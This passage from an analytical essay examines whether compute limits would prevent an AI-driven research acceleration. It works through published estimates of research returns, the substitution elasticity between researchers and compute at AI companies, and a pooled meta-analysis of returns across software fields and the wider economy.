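If compute gets two thirds of the weight, multiplying the number of researchers by eight only doubles the research input, and the lab-based estimate falls to about 0.32.

Ho and Whitfill apply the same discount to their estimates from paper counts, and all the central values drop below one. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the estimate for vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the very top of the range for language models stays above one, at 1.07. The discount is more sensitive to the weight than r is. A compute share of 59% leaves 0.40, and a share of 75% leaves 0.23.

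Using a faster estimate of efficiency growth, the sixfold yearly gain from benchmark scores, raises the discounted figure to only 0.52. Efficiency would have to grow about 32-fold a year for the figure to reach one. Among the published rates for training efficiency, only MIRI's range of 16-fold to 60-fold includes that rate.

The discount's assumptions are more doubtful than its arithmetic. One assumption is that each input's contribution can be inferred from OpenAI's budget. A company that can't find good researchers quickly enough may keep buying chips even though another researcher would add more per dollar. In that case, the true weight on labour is higher than the weight inferred from the budget.

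Borrowing the weight from another field would also change the answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labour share of 70%, based on economy-wide US research spending. With that weight, OpenAI's growth rates give an r of 1.12, or 0.78 after the discount. The discounted value is still below one, but it is more than twice the value from OpenAI's own budget share.

The calculation also assumes that an automated researcher is equivalent to a human one at every scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, observes (2026) that agents currently beat people on small research budgets but lose to them on large ones, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. Until that changes, doubling the number of agents would not count as doubling L.

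An estimate of r that counts borrowed ideas needs a similar discount if nobody automates the research that produces them. In the illustration with universities, r rose to 1.27, but the company's own labour then supplies only two ninths of the research input. The discounted figure for a company that automates alone is therefore 0.28, slightly lower than before. A forecaster who raises r to allow for outside ideas should also say who will keep producing those ideas at the faster pace.

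The most important assumption is how easily labour can substitute for compute. The formula K^ε L^(1−ε) has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly one, so enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, though at a worsening rate. If σ is above one, labour replaces compute so easily that the discount eventually disappears and the condition is again r > 1. If σ is below one, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research input, however many researchers are added.

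### Two answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, contains the first estimates of σ for leading AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of employees, their wages, the amount of research compute and its price.

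The method looks at how companies respond to prices. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and p the price of compute. Suppose that wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with σ of one would double its compute per employee, and a company with σ of zero wouldn't change it at all. Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, at which compute per employee would rise sixfold. On this evidence, researchers and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

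The second specification starts from a different idea of what researchers need. If a method has to prove itself at nearly the size of the best current model, then what counts is the number of such frontier experiments, E. Whitfill and Wu define it as

E = xK_res/K_train

where K_res is research compute, K_train is the compute for training the company's main models, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. With E in place of compute, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers without additional frontier experiments would add nothing.

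The disagreement comes from which price is used. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could easily replace labour. But the main training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became relatively more expensive, they evidently could not easily replace them with labour.

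| Data and method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks. That is true of the right-hand column, but the results in the left-hand column are less secure. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from above one to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from one. Neither is the estimate for 2020 onwards, which has a standard error of 0.67.

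Whitfill and Wu argue for the frontier specification by pointing out that adding the size of the main training runs to the regression changes σ completely, which shouldn't happen if raw compute were the right input. This argument is less persuasive because their data on research compute aren't independent of their data on training. They had only one report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, so they set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the frontier version accounts for 98% of the variation.

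The same assumption implies that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, unless researchers got better at extrapolating. If researchers and experiments had to come in fixed proportions, companies with a constant number of experiments would have had no reason to hire more people, but they hired very quickly. So either the companies were running more useful experiments than the data imply, or the proportions aren't fixed.

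The absolute amounts look wrong too. The method implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was worth roughly $30 million, but the company budgeted $1 billion for it. An error of the same proportion every year wouldn't affect σ, because the regression relies on changes within each company, but with a gap this large, it's hard to assume that the proportion stayed constant.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that σ is somewhat below one. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate it at 0.7 to 0.8 between research labour and research equipment in the United States from 1968 to 2019. Patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, close to the 3.4% growth of research equipment and well above the 2.1% growth of research labour. They conclude that researchers have lacked the equipment to find ideas, and that ideas haven't become harder to find. If so,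 an analyst who ignores equipment will mistake the shortage for a high β. The conclusion depends heavily on using patents to measure output, and patent applications may have grown because companies became keener to patent.

### How low a ceiling would be

A σ below one rules out endless acceleration on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find or experiments get cheaper. It doesn't rule out a large temporary speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster research could go with unlimited labour and today's compute. If α is compute's share of research spending at the start, the highest possible speed-up is

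(1/α)^(σ/(1−σ))

Forethought sets α at 50%. The last column of the table uses Ho and Whitfill's two thirds instead.

| Source of σ | σ | Highest speed-up, α = 1/2 | Highest speed-up, α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing | 0.70 | 5 | 2.6 |
| US research, upper estimate | 0.80 | 16 | 5 |
| Forethought's lower limit for AI research | 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| AI companies, different compute prices | 0.89 | 330 | 30 |

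A small change in σ makes a very large difference here, and so does the compute share, which Forethought treats as less important. The ceilings are also based on a λ of one. With a lower λ, a given increase in research input speeds up progress by less.

Forethought argues that ceilings below 10 are implausible because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the process more efficient. Workers have far fewer such opportunities in manufacturing, the source of the 0.7 estimate for σ. The usual estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. These are good reasons to distrust a σ borrowed from manufacturing but weaker reasons to choose any particular higher value, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic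 could accept a low ceiling.

Forethought's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and one, which implies that limited compute would hardly slow an intelligence explosion early on but may well stop it later. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### Whether software makes experiments cheaper

Forethought's strongest reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips is fixed. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs to research would then grow as the software improves.

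Suppose that the number of experiments on fixed hardware grows in proportion to A^ψ. If ψ is one, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of experiments. If ψ is zero, the number never changes. Research input with σ = 1 then grows as A^(1−ε+εψ), and the condition for acceleration becomes

(1 − ε + εψ)r > 1

When σ is below one, the slower-growing input eventually determines the pace of research. If ψ is at most one, that input is experiments, so the condition is ψr > 1. If ψ equals one, both conditions reduce to r > 1 and there is no discount for fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill's division by three is therefore the special case in which better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need.

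Chan and colleagues use an average r of 1.39 from three fields of AI. At that value, ψ would have to exceed 0.58 if σ is one and 0.72 if σ is below one. At the lab-based estimate of 0.96, even a ψ of one isn't quite enough.

The counter-reply is that companies use better software to build more capable models, so the experiments that matter also become more demanding. Chan and colleagues point out that the gains cancel out in the frontier specification. Efficiency reduces the compute an experiment needs in the same proportion as it makes the main training run more powerful, so the number of frontier experiments does not change, which amounts to a ψ of zero.

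A company could escape this by no longer trying to train more capable models and instead using each gain to train equally capable ones with less compute. It could then run more and more experiments at that level. It would get many more automated researchers but no better ones, at least until it resumed training larger models.

Better extrapolation is another way to keep the number of useful experiments growing. A constant x, however large, doesn't change the conditions for acceleration, because that number still doesn't grow. So x has to keep rising, which means AI researchers must learn to predict full-scale results from an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve on this. But small runs are less informative when gains depend on scale. For example,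 comparing transformers with LSTMs only in tiny models would have led researchers to badly underestimate the transformer.

Forethought also points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. But the companies making the advances were also acquiring a growing share of the world's chips, so their own capacity for frontier experiments may not have fallen at all. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show whether it did.

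Some research needs little compute. Chan and colleagues mention algorithmic advances that need no experiments and approaches that depend less on computation. Forethought adds scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Research can continue if even one of these routes is available, but the formulas with a low σ assume that every route needs compute in much the same proportion.

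### Which estimates are most exposed

Language model research is the most exposed, because an experiment usually requires training a model and the best models are extremely expensive to train. It also borrows many ideas from vision and from academic research generally.

Erdil and colleagues counted only authors as research input in computer vision and reinforcement learning, although researchers in these fields were also training networks on rapidly improving hardware. The number of vision authors grew by 0.64 log points a year. If vision's research compute grew as fast as OpenAI's, the naive r would fall from 1.45 to 1.07 with a compute weight of one third, or to 0.86 with a weight of two thirds. Both estimates assume that compute keeps growing. On fixed hardware they drop to 0.72 and 0.29, unless better software reduces the compute that experiments need.

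A shortage of compute affects solver research much less, because one ordinary computer could run a program through the whole SAT contest in about two days. Doubts about how many programmers companies employ, and about the speed-ups, matter far more for solvers than this.

The chess estimate, an r of 0.83, is unusual in needing no correction for omitted hardware, because the number of completed tests already reflects compute. But on fixed hardware the number of tests can't grow. The fitted β of 0.476 then implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 39% longer than the last, instead of 6%, unless programmers choose better changes to test.

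### Experiments that would measure the inputs

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data, and they propose experiments instead. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Random assignment would remove a problem in all the company data, which is that the most promising projects tend to get both the best people and the most chips.

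A trial that varied only the budgets would measure ε_K directly, without assuming competitive markets. Estimating σ would also require varying labour, to see whether a larger team can make up for a smaller budget. Whitfill and Wu likewise plan randomized trials to estimate σ.

Another proposal is to take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If small runs reliably predict which methods win, x is large and compute is less of an obstacle. Repeating the test with methods from different years would show whether x is rising, as acceleration on fixed hardware requires.

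Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of the progress in software comes from better data. Existing studies compare published models that differ in both algorithms and training data, whereas an experimenter could change one at a time. If better data explained most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, though they note that AI systems can also improve data, for example by filtering it or writing new training problems.

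Companies could answer some of these questions from their own financial records. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those reports, analysts would no longer have to assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, though they would still need randomization.

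The experiments also have limits, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Testing whether a method works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies can afford. A trial might also vary the number of researchers per chip only tenfold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands.

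## How much returns differ between fields

The five software estimates of r from 2024 run from 0.83 for chess to 3.54 for SAT solvers. If the fields really differ this much, even a precise estimate for one is of limited use in predicting another. Averaging across fields would give a better guide than any single estimate if the fourfold gap is mostly measurement error. Outside software, the estimates differ far more, and economists have argued for years about how much of that spread is real.

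### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known comparison is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people researching it. They found research productivity falling in almost every area they studied, which means that keeping a technology growing at a fixed rate took more and more researchers.

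Direct counts of researchers were rarely available, so the number was usually estimated by dividing a field's research spending by the average income of college-educated men. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired. The "effective" number includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented recruits if they earn less.

With λ set to one, the exponent β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Setting λ to one makes little difference to r where growth is steady, because a lower λ would lower β in the same proportion.

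The table gives the values of β from the 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, with r calculated as 1/β. Ranges come from different measures of research or of output.

| Field | Period | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| US firms | Three decades from 1980 | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 (at β = 2.5) |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
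| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The published version has a β of 3.1 for the US economy, so r is about 0.32, the figure most people quote. The estimate of r for chips is 36 times the lowest estimate for corn.

Chips have the highest returns in the table, even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. But by 2014 the transistor count had doubled more than 21 times, or grown about three million-fold, so the 18-fold fall in research productivity is small by comparison. Corn yields less than doubled between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity in corn fell between 12-fold and 52-fold. So falling research productivity doesn't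 imply an r below one. Research productivity falls in every field with a positive β if the technology keeps improving, and it fell quickly in chips because companies expanded chip research so fast.

Part of the gap also comes from the units used to measure progress. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness doubled only once for every four doublings in the number of transistors, r would be 5 for transistors and 1.25 for usefulness. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

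Medicine has no entry in the table because its output doesn't grow exponentially. US life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years a decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured progress against a disease in years of life saved, multiplying the disease's share of deaths by the years a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They measured research by counting either all publications about the disease or only those about clinical trials. Each trial publication on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but to just over one by 2006. The figure had been rising between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so research productivity can rise for a while before it falls, a pattern that a constant β can't describe.

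For firms, the measures of output were growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. The firms' r is around one, compared with roughly 0.3 for the whole economy. A firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the economy's output. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm shrank, reasoning that innovation doesn't cause shrinking, and this probably raises the estimate. The firms also differed greatly. Among 1,712 firms with data for two decades, research productivity rose in 22%, and it changed by less than 1% a year in only 3%.

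The decline in research productivity extends beyond the United States. Boeing and Hünermund found it in China and Germany using three decades of firm-level data, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Is research productivity declining in China and Germany?* (2020).

### What counts as research, and what counts as an idea

Much of this spread depends on which research the analyst counts. For cotton, research spending on better seeds alone grew by 5.9% a year, which gives a β of 2.5. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection lowers the growth to 1.3% a year and β to −0.9, which would mean that cotton yields were getting easier to improve. For chips, six ways of counting companies' research spending give falls in research productivity ranging from 8-fold to 352-fold. The largest falls come from counting only Intel, or only Intel and AMD. Intel did just 0.4% of the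 industry's research in 1971, so its spending grew from a tiny base. Counting Intel alone gives an r of 2.6, while the narrowest count across the whole industry gives 7.3.

In a 2021 critique, Guzey and colleagues rejected productivity as a measure of innovation. According to Erdil and colleagues, Guzey's group also argued that the findings do not hold under reasonable changes to how research is measured, especially for chips.

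Corn shows how much β can depend on which research is counted. According to the OECD, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. That gain was 1.5% of the yield at the start and 1.0% at the end. Bloom and colleagues would call the falling percentage evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Their critics would say that the same effort kept producing the same gain. Both views fit the Jones law. Growth fell by a third as yields rose by half, so β is 1, and if λ is also 1, so is r. Bloom and colleagues' β for corn is between 4.5 and 7.2 because they counted only research aimed at corn, which grew at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from which research they include, though they also cover somewhat different years.

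*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) objects that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the research done in the same period. In farming, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises yields over many years and also loses value over time. A constant delay between research and growth would not be a problem if research had always grown at the same rate. But if research grew quickly and then levelled off, the method compares today's researchers with progress that earlier researchers made possible.

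The output measure has a different weakness, because productivity rises only when people use an idea. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a 2025 study in which Fort and colleagues counted patents instead. The average US firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of the increase. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, have tripled per dollar. The essay concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas, since less productive firms have taken market share from more productive ones.

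Patents are also an imperfect measure, because their number changes with patent law. Fort and colleagues also found that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which could mean weaker markets or less valuable ideas. The difference matters when applying an estimate of r from one field to another. If r for the whole economy is low because farmers and firms adopt inventions slowly, it would be too pessimistic for software, since an AI company can use a more efficient program immediately.

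### Does research explain US productivity at all?

Erdil and colleagues fitted their stochastic version of the Jones law to the US productivity data and found an r of 0.245, close to the original 0.32. Dividing productivity growth (1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014) by research growth (5.15% a year) gives almost the same answer, 0.27.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are imprecise. The fitted λ is 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and the fitted β is 5.42 (standard error 2.51). A test of whether λ differs from zero gives a p-value of 0.13, so the data can't rule out that productivity would have grown just as it did with no increase in research.

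In the US data, productivity and research rose together for decades, with a correlation of 0.974 between their logarithms. This makes it hard to separate the effect of more research from the effect of more advanced technology, which requires years in which one rose and the other did not. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ shrinks the useful sample to 1 − ρ² of its size, so 67 years of data are worth only about three.

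The correlation affects the estimate of r much less, provided that research drives productivity. In six of 100 resamplings of the data, λ came out negative, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress. With all the resamplings included, the standard error of r is 17.4. Excluding those six reduces it to 0.056 and gives a median r of 0.25. So anyone who already believes that research drives productivity can use these data to estimate r at about 0.25, but the data give little reason for that belief. Erdil and colleagues conclude that this strengthens the case of critics such as Guzey.

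Economists also have to infer productivity from a model because they cannot observe it directly. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of China's annual productivity growth between 1978 and 2004, one of 3.6% and the other close to zero. The estimates differ mainly because they rely on different figures for China's output in 1978. Dividing each by the growth rate of research would give a sizeable r for the first and an r close to zero for the second.

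### Separating real differences from noise

Bloom and colleagues' values of β come without standard errors, so nobody can tell how much of the 36-fold spread is noise. The five software estimates do have margins of error, and a method from medical statistics called random-effects pooling can use them. It treats each field's estimate as the sum of three parts:

ln r_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here μ is the average across all fields of this kind, u_i is how much field i really differs from that average, and e_i is the error in measuring field i. The real differences have standard deviation τ, which is the same for every field and has to be estimated. The errors have standard deviation s_i, which comes from the published margin for each field. Logarithms suit a ratio like r because they place 0.5 and 2 equally far from 1.

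The following illustration uses the 2024 estimates and is not a published finding. The middle 90% of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so s_i is the width of each published 90% range (in logs) divided by 3.29. For chess, s_i is the standard error divided by the estimate, 0.15/0.825.

| Field | r | ln r | s_i | Weight in the average | r after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
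| Chess | 0.825 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 35% | 0.89 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 26% | 1.41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 13% | 1.42 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.26 | 0.51 | 17% | 2.0 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 10% | 1.29 |

The usual test for real differences starts by assuming there are none. In that case the best single estimate is an average with weights of 1/s_i², which is 1.08. The statistic Q then adds up how far each field lies from this average m, relative to its own error:

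Q = Σ (ln r_i − m)² / s_i²

If returns differed between fields only because of noise, Q would be about 4, one less than the number of fields. The actual Q is 8.7, and noise alone would produce a value at least that high about 7% of the time. SAT solvers contribute 5.4 of the 8.7, and chess contributes 2.2.

The excess over 4 yields an estimate of τ. With w_i = 1/s_i² and k fields, the standard formula (from DerSimonian and Laird) is

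τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i)

which gives a τ of 0.43. If that is right, a typical field's r is about 50% above the average or a third below it.

The last column gives the method's estimate for each field after adjusting for noise. The adjustment moves imprecise estimates strongly towards the average and precise ones only slightly. The estimate for SAT solvers falls from 3.54 to 2.0, while the one for chess hardly changes. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest falls from more than four to a little over two.

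### The average field and the next one

The pooled average r is 1.36, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 2.3. That interval describes the average across many fields, so it doesn't apply to AI research or any other single field. Measuring more fields would shrink the interval towards zero width, but it wouldn't reduce a new field's u, which is its difference from the average.

The variance for a new field is τ² plus the squared standard error of the average, or 0.181 + 0.075. Because τ is estimated from only five fields, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and a common correction replaces it with 3.18. The 95% range for a new field's r is then 0.27 to 6.8, compared with 0.5 to 3.7 under the usual multiplier. Even with hundreds of fields, the range would only narrow to about 0.6 to 3.1 if τ stayed at 0.43.

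By this calculation, r has about a 70% chance of being above one in a new field. The range is wide enough to include Bloom and colleagues' estimates for both the US economy and computer chips. Only the estimates for crops fall mostly below it.

These results depend heavily on SAT solvers, the field with the weakest source. The estimate of its efficiency growth came from applying Moore's law to one sentence in an abstract. A slower rate based on measured hardware speeds gives a naive r of about 1.8. The table repeats the calculation with that value for SAT solvers, without SAT solvers, and with a larger error for chess. Alternative conversions from Elo to computation give a chess r between 0.56 and 2.0, so an s_i of 0.40 is more realistic for chess than 0.18.

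| Version | Q (expected from noise) | τ | Average r (95% interval) | 95% range for a new field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five fields | 8.7 (4) | 0.43 | 1.36 (0.80 to 2.3) | 0.27 to 6.8 |
| Larger error for chess | 5.2 (4) | 0.26 | 1.44 (0.89 to 2.3) | 0.46 to 4.5 |
| SAT solvers at 1.8 | 4.2 (4) | 0.08 | 1.04 (0.77 to 1.4) | 0.60 to 1.8 |
| Without SAT solvers | 2.8 (3) | 0 | 0.97 (0.72 to 1.3) | 0.51 to 1.9 |

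Without SAT solvers, the remaining four fields differ by less than noise alone would produce, and the average drops below one. Returns could still differ greatly between fields, because four imprecise estimates are not enough to rule that out. The 95% range for τ, made up of every value compatible with the observed Q, runs from zero to about 1.0 without SAT solvers and from zero to about 1.5 with them. At a τ of 1.0, a typical field's r would be 2.7 times the average or 1/2.7 of it. The ranges in the last two rows are too narrow because they are calculated as if τ were known to be nearly zero.

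### Why the five fields are a poor sample

The published ranges leave out much of the error. They are calculated as if each field's rate of progress were known exactly, but some rates are very uncertain, particularly the one for vision. Erdil and colleagues also found that the way a model represents luck substantially affects the estimates of λ, β and r. If the errors were larger, noise would explain more of the spread between fields, so τ would be lower. Converting the ranges into standard errors is also only approximate. On a log scale, the range for SAT solvers extends much further below the median than above it, and treating it as symmetrical exaggerates the conflict with the other fields.

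Shared methods can make returns look more similar across fields than they are. The four estimates for fields other than chess use the same database of papers and the same prior, which pulls each of them towards the naive estimate. A mistake in the prior or the database could push all four in the same direction, and the pooling would count the resulting similarity as agreement between independent fields.

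Chess has the lowest r of the five fields, but it is also the only one with enough data to fit β and λ directly. Estimating r for chess by dividing growth rates, as in the other fields, gives 2.4, the second highest after SAT solvers at 4.17. Some of the apparent difference between chess and vision may therefore come from the two ways of estimating r.

The outputs also differ, from the computation needed to run a chess program to the amount of practice a reinforcement learning system needs. Because r depends on the unit of output, τ reflects differences between units as well as between fields. An average of these r values has no clear meaning, and an r of one is the threshold for acceleration for only some of them.

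The choice of fields depended largely on what data were available. Bloom and colleagues say they mainly selected cases for which they could find data on both ideas and research, and had to abandon many others. Erdil and colleagues needed fields with a published rate of progress, and people tend to publish doubling times for technologies that are visibly doubling. No efficiency series came out of the long standstill in protein structure prediction, when r was close to zero on the raw score, so that period is not among the five cases. This selection probably makes the average too high for software in general. It matters less for AI research, which is also improving fast and attracting people who measure it. Selection can also lower an estimate, as it probably did for linear programming, where the figure covers only a period of slow progress.

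### Carrying results from one setting to another

Development economists face a similar problem when they use a trial in one country to predict what the same programme would do in another. Eva Vivalt, in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), compared the results of several hundred studies and found that the effects of similar programmes varied widely. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, and taking features like this into account made the results of new studies easier to predict.

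Rachael Meager's *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019) is more encouraging. Meager combined seven randomized trials of small loans, using a Bayesian method related to random-effects pooling, and found that much of the apparent difference in the loans' effects between places was noise. Nearly all the remaining difference came from the minority of households that ran a business before the loans became available.

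The equivalent for returns to research would be to find features that predict a field's r, such as its age, how much it costs to test an idea, or how much computation researchers need. The forecaster could then compare AI research with the fields most like it. Five estimates are too few to test even one feature, because a single field could create or hide a pattern. Vivalt's result about governments also suggests that returns could change when a different kind of organisation does the research. Volunteers and academics did much of the research behind these estimates, while AI companies would do the automated research.

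Meager also applied her method to better data than the software estimates provide. Every trial assigned loans at random and recorded similar outcomes, such as household profits and spending. None of the software estimates comes from an experiment, and they measure different outputs.

Economists have pooled estimates of the two exponents before, though not for software. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Neves and Sequeira, which found that new ideas get only slightly harder to produce as the stock of ideas grows. This fits poorly with the high β for the US economy. A companion analysis from 2020 found fairly strong diminishing returns to having more researchers work at the same time. That points to a λ well below one, whereas the median λ is above one in every software field except chess.

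Even a poor estimate from the field of interest can be more informative than one borrowed from another field. Tadepalli gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for returns to AI research, based on growth in AI efficiency and in AI companies' staff. The top of that interval is less than six times the bottom, compared with 25 times for the range that the five software fields imply. Among other problems, Tadepalli's interval doesn't allow for experimental compute, and measures of AI efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, but the interval doesn't have to include uncertainty about how AI research differs from chess.

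## Forecasts that apply one field's estimate to a wider one

The five software estimates suggest that r for a new field could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 7, so a forecaster who uses an estimate outside the field it came from needs a reason to expect it to hold there. Three prominent forecasts extend results based on data from computer vision, alone or combined with data from other fields of AI. One extends them to all American research, and the other two to AI research done by AI systems.

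### From two vision tasks to the US economy

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, asked how fast productivity would grow if researchers in every field adopted deep learning. They argue that the number of researchers can't outgrow the population for long, but companies can buy more capital, in this case computers, as the economy grows. If research comes to depend more on computers, economic growth pays for more computing power, which speeds up research and raises growth again.

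They collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two tasks, classifying ImageNet photographs and locating objects in pictures. To these they fitted a production function for ideas:

dA/dt = B A^(1−β) S^h C^k

Here S is the human capital of the team behind a model, C is the computation used to train it, and B is a constant. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they converted it into odds. A model that is right 80% of the time has an A of 4 (80/20), and one that is right 90% of the time has an A of 9. They credited each model with its gain over the older models researchers then used for comparison.

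S comes from a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network compressed the authors' records into a single number, S, and used it to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal. On papers held back from training, S explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as the number of earlier publications.

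With both tasks combined, the exponent on computation, k, is between 0.145 and 0.176, and the exponent on human capital, h, is between 0.278 and 0.298. Doubling computation is associated with 11% to 13% more progress, and doubling human capital with 21% to 23% more. In a competitive market, a research organisation would divide its budget in proportion to the exponents, so computing would receive k/(k + h), or 34% to 37%. Fitting the tasks separately widens this range to 29% to 44%. American universities spend about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software, so vision research is roughly five times as capital-intensive as university research in science and engineering.

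In the growth model that Besiroglu and colleagues use, productivity eventually grows at the rate

g = n(k + h)/(β − k)

where n is population growth. They set β to 0.5 and h to 0.4, based on earlier economic studies, and chose k so that computing's share of research spending matched the share in vision. With the population growing by 1% a year, productivity then grows by 2.1% to 2.4% a year. The US average between 1948 and 2021 was 1.2%, which is why they conclude that productivity growth could roughly double.

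Only the capital share in this calculation comes from vision. The vision data can't be used to estimate β because the fits compare models from the same year, and their developers could all build on the same earlier ideas. The table shows how much the result depends on the numbers from elsewhere.

| Exponents used | Growth with a 6% capital share | Growth with vision's capital share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
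| As in the paper (β = 0.5, h = 0.4) | 0.9% | 2.1% to 2.4% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Vision's own values of h and k, with β = 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.2% to 1.5% | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| β = 3.1, with h + k = 1 | 0.33% | 0.36% to 0.37% | 1.1 |

The last row uses Bloom and colleagues' β for the US economy, and with that value deep learning raises productivity growth by only a tenth. At the other extreme, the formula with the paper's exponents has no steady growth rate once the capital share passes 56%, and OpenAI's share in 2024 was at least 59%.

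The capital share depends on how one measures human capital, which has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. With the same data, replacing S with its square root would double h and lower the capital share from 34% to 21%.

They defend extending their estimate from vision to other research by pointing out that deep learning uses much the same methods everywhere. Their data include transformers, which researchers also apply to computer code, chemistry and biology, and the best model size for a given amount of computation follows a similar rule for images, language and mathematics. These are good reasons to expect computation to matter about as much in building other deep learning models. But the model is the product of vision research, while a chemist who uses one still has to pay for a laboratory, so the vision data don't show that the chemist would spend a third of the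 budget on computing.

Vision researchers also have plenty of labelled images. Where data are scarce, extra computation may achieve less, and Besiroglu and colleagues give protein folding as an example. They expect people to pay for better data wherever the research is valuable enough. That happened with proteins, but it took decades.

The paper lists other limitations, some of which could push the estimate up and others down. The sample contains only models whose developers reported enough detail to calculate the computation, and these developers may have used computation unusually well, which would make k too high. The data cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it, and this kind of error tends to make k too low. Slow adoption of deep learning would also delay the faster growth.

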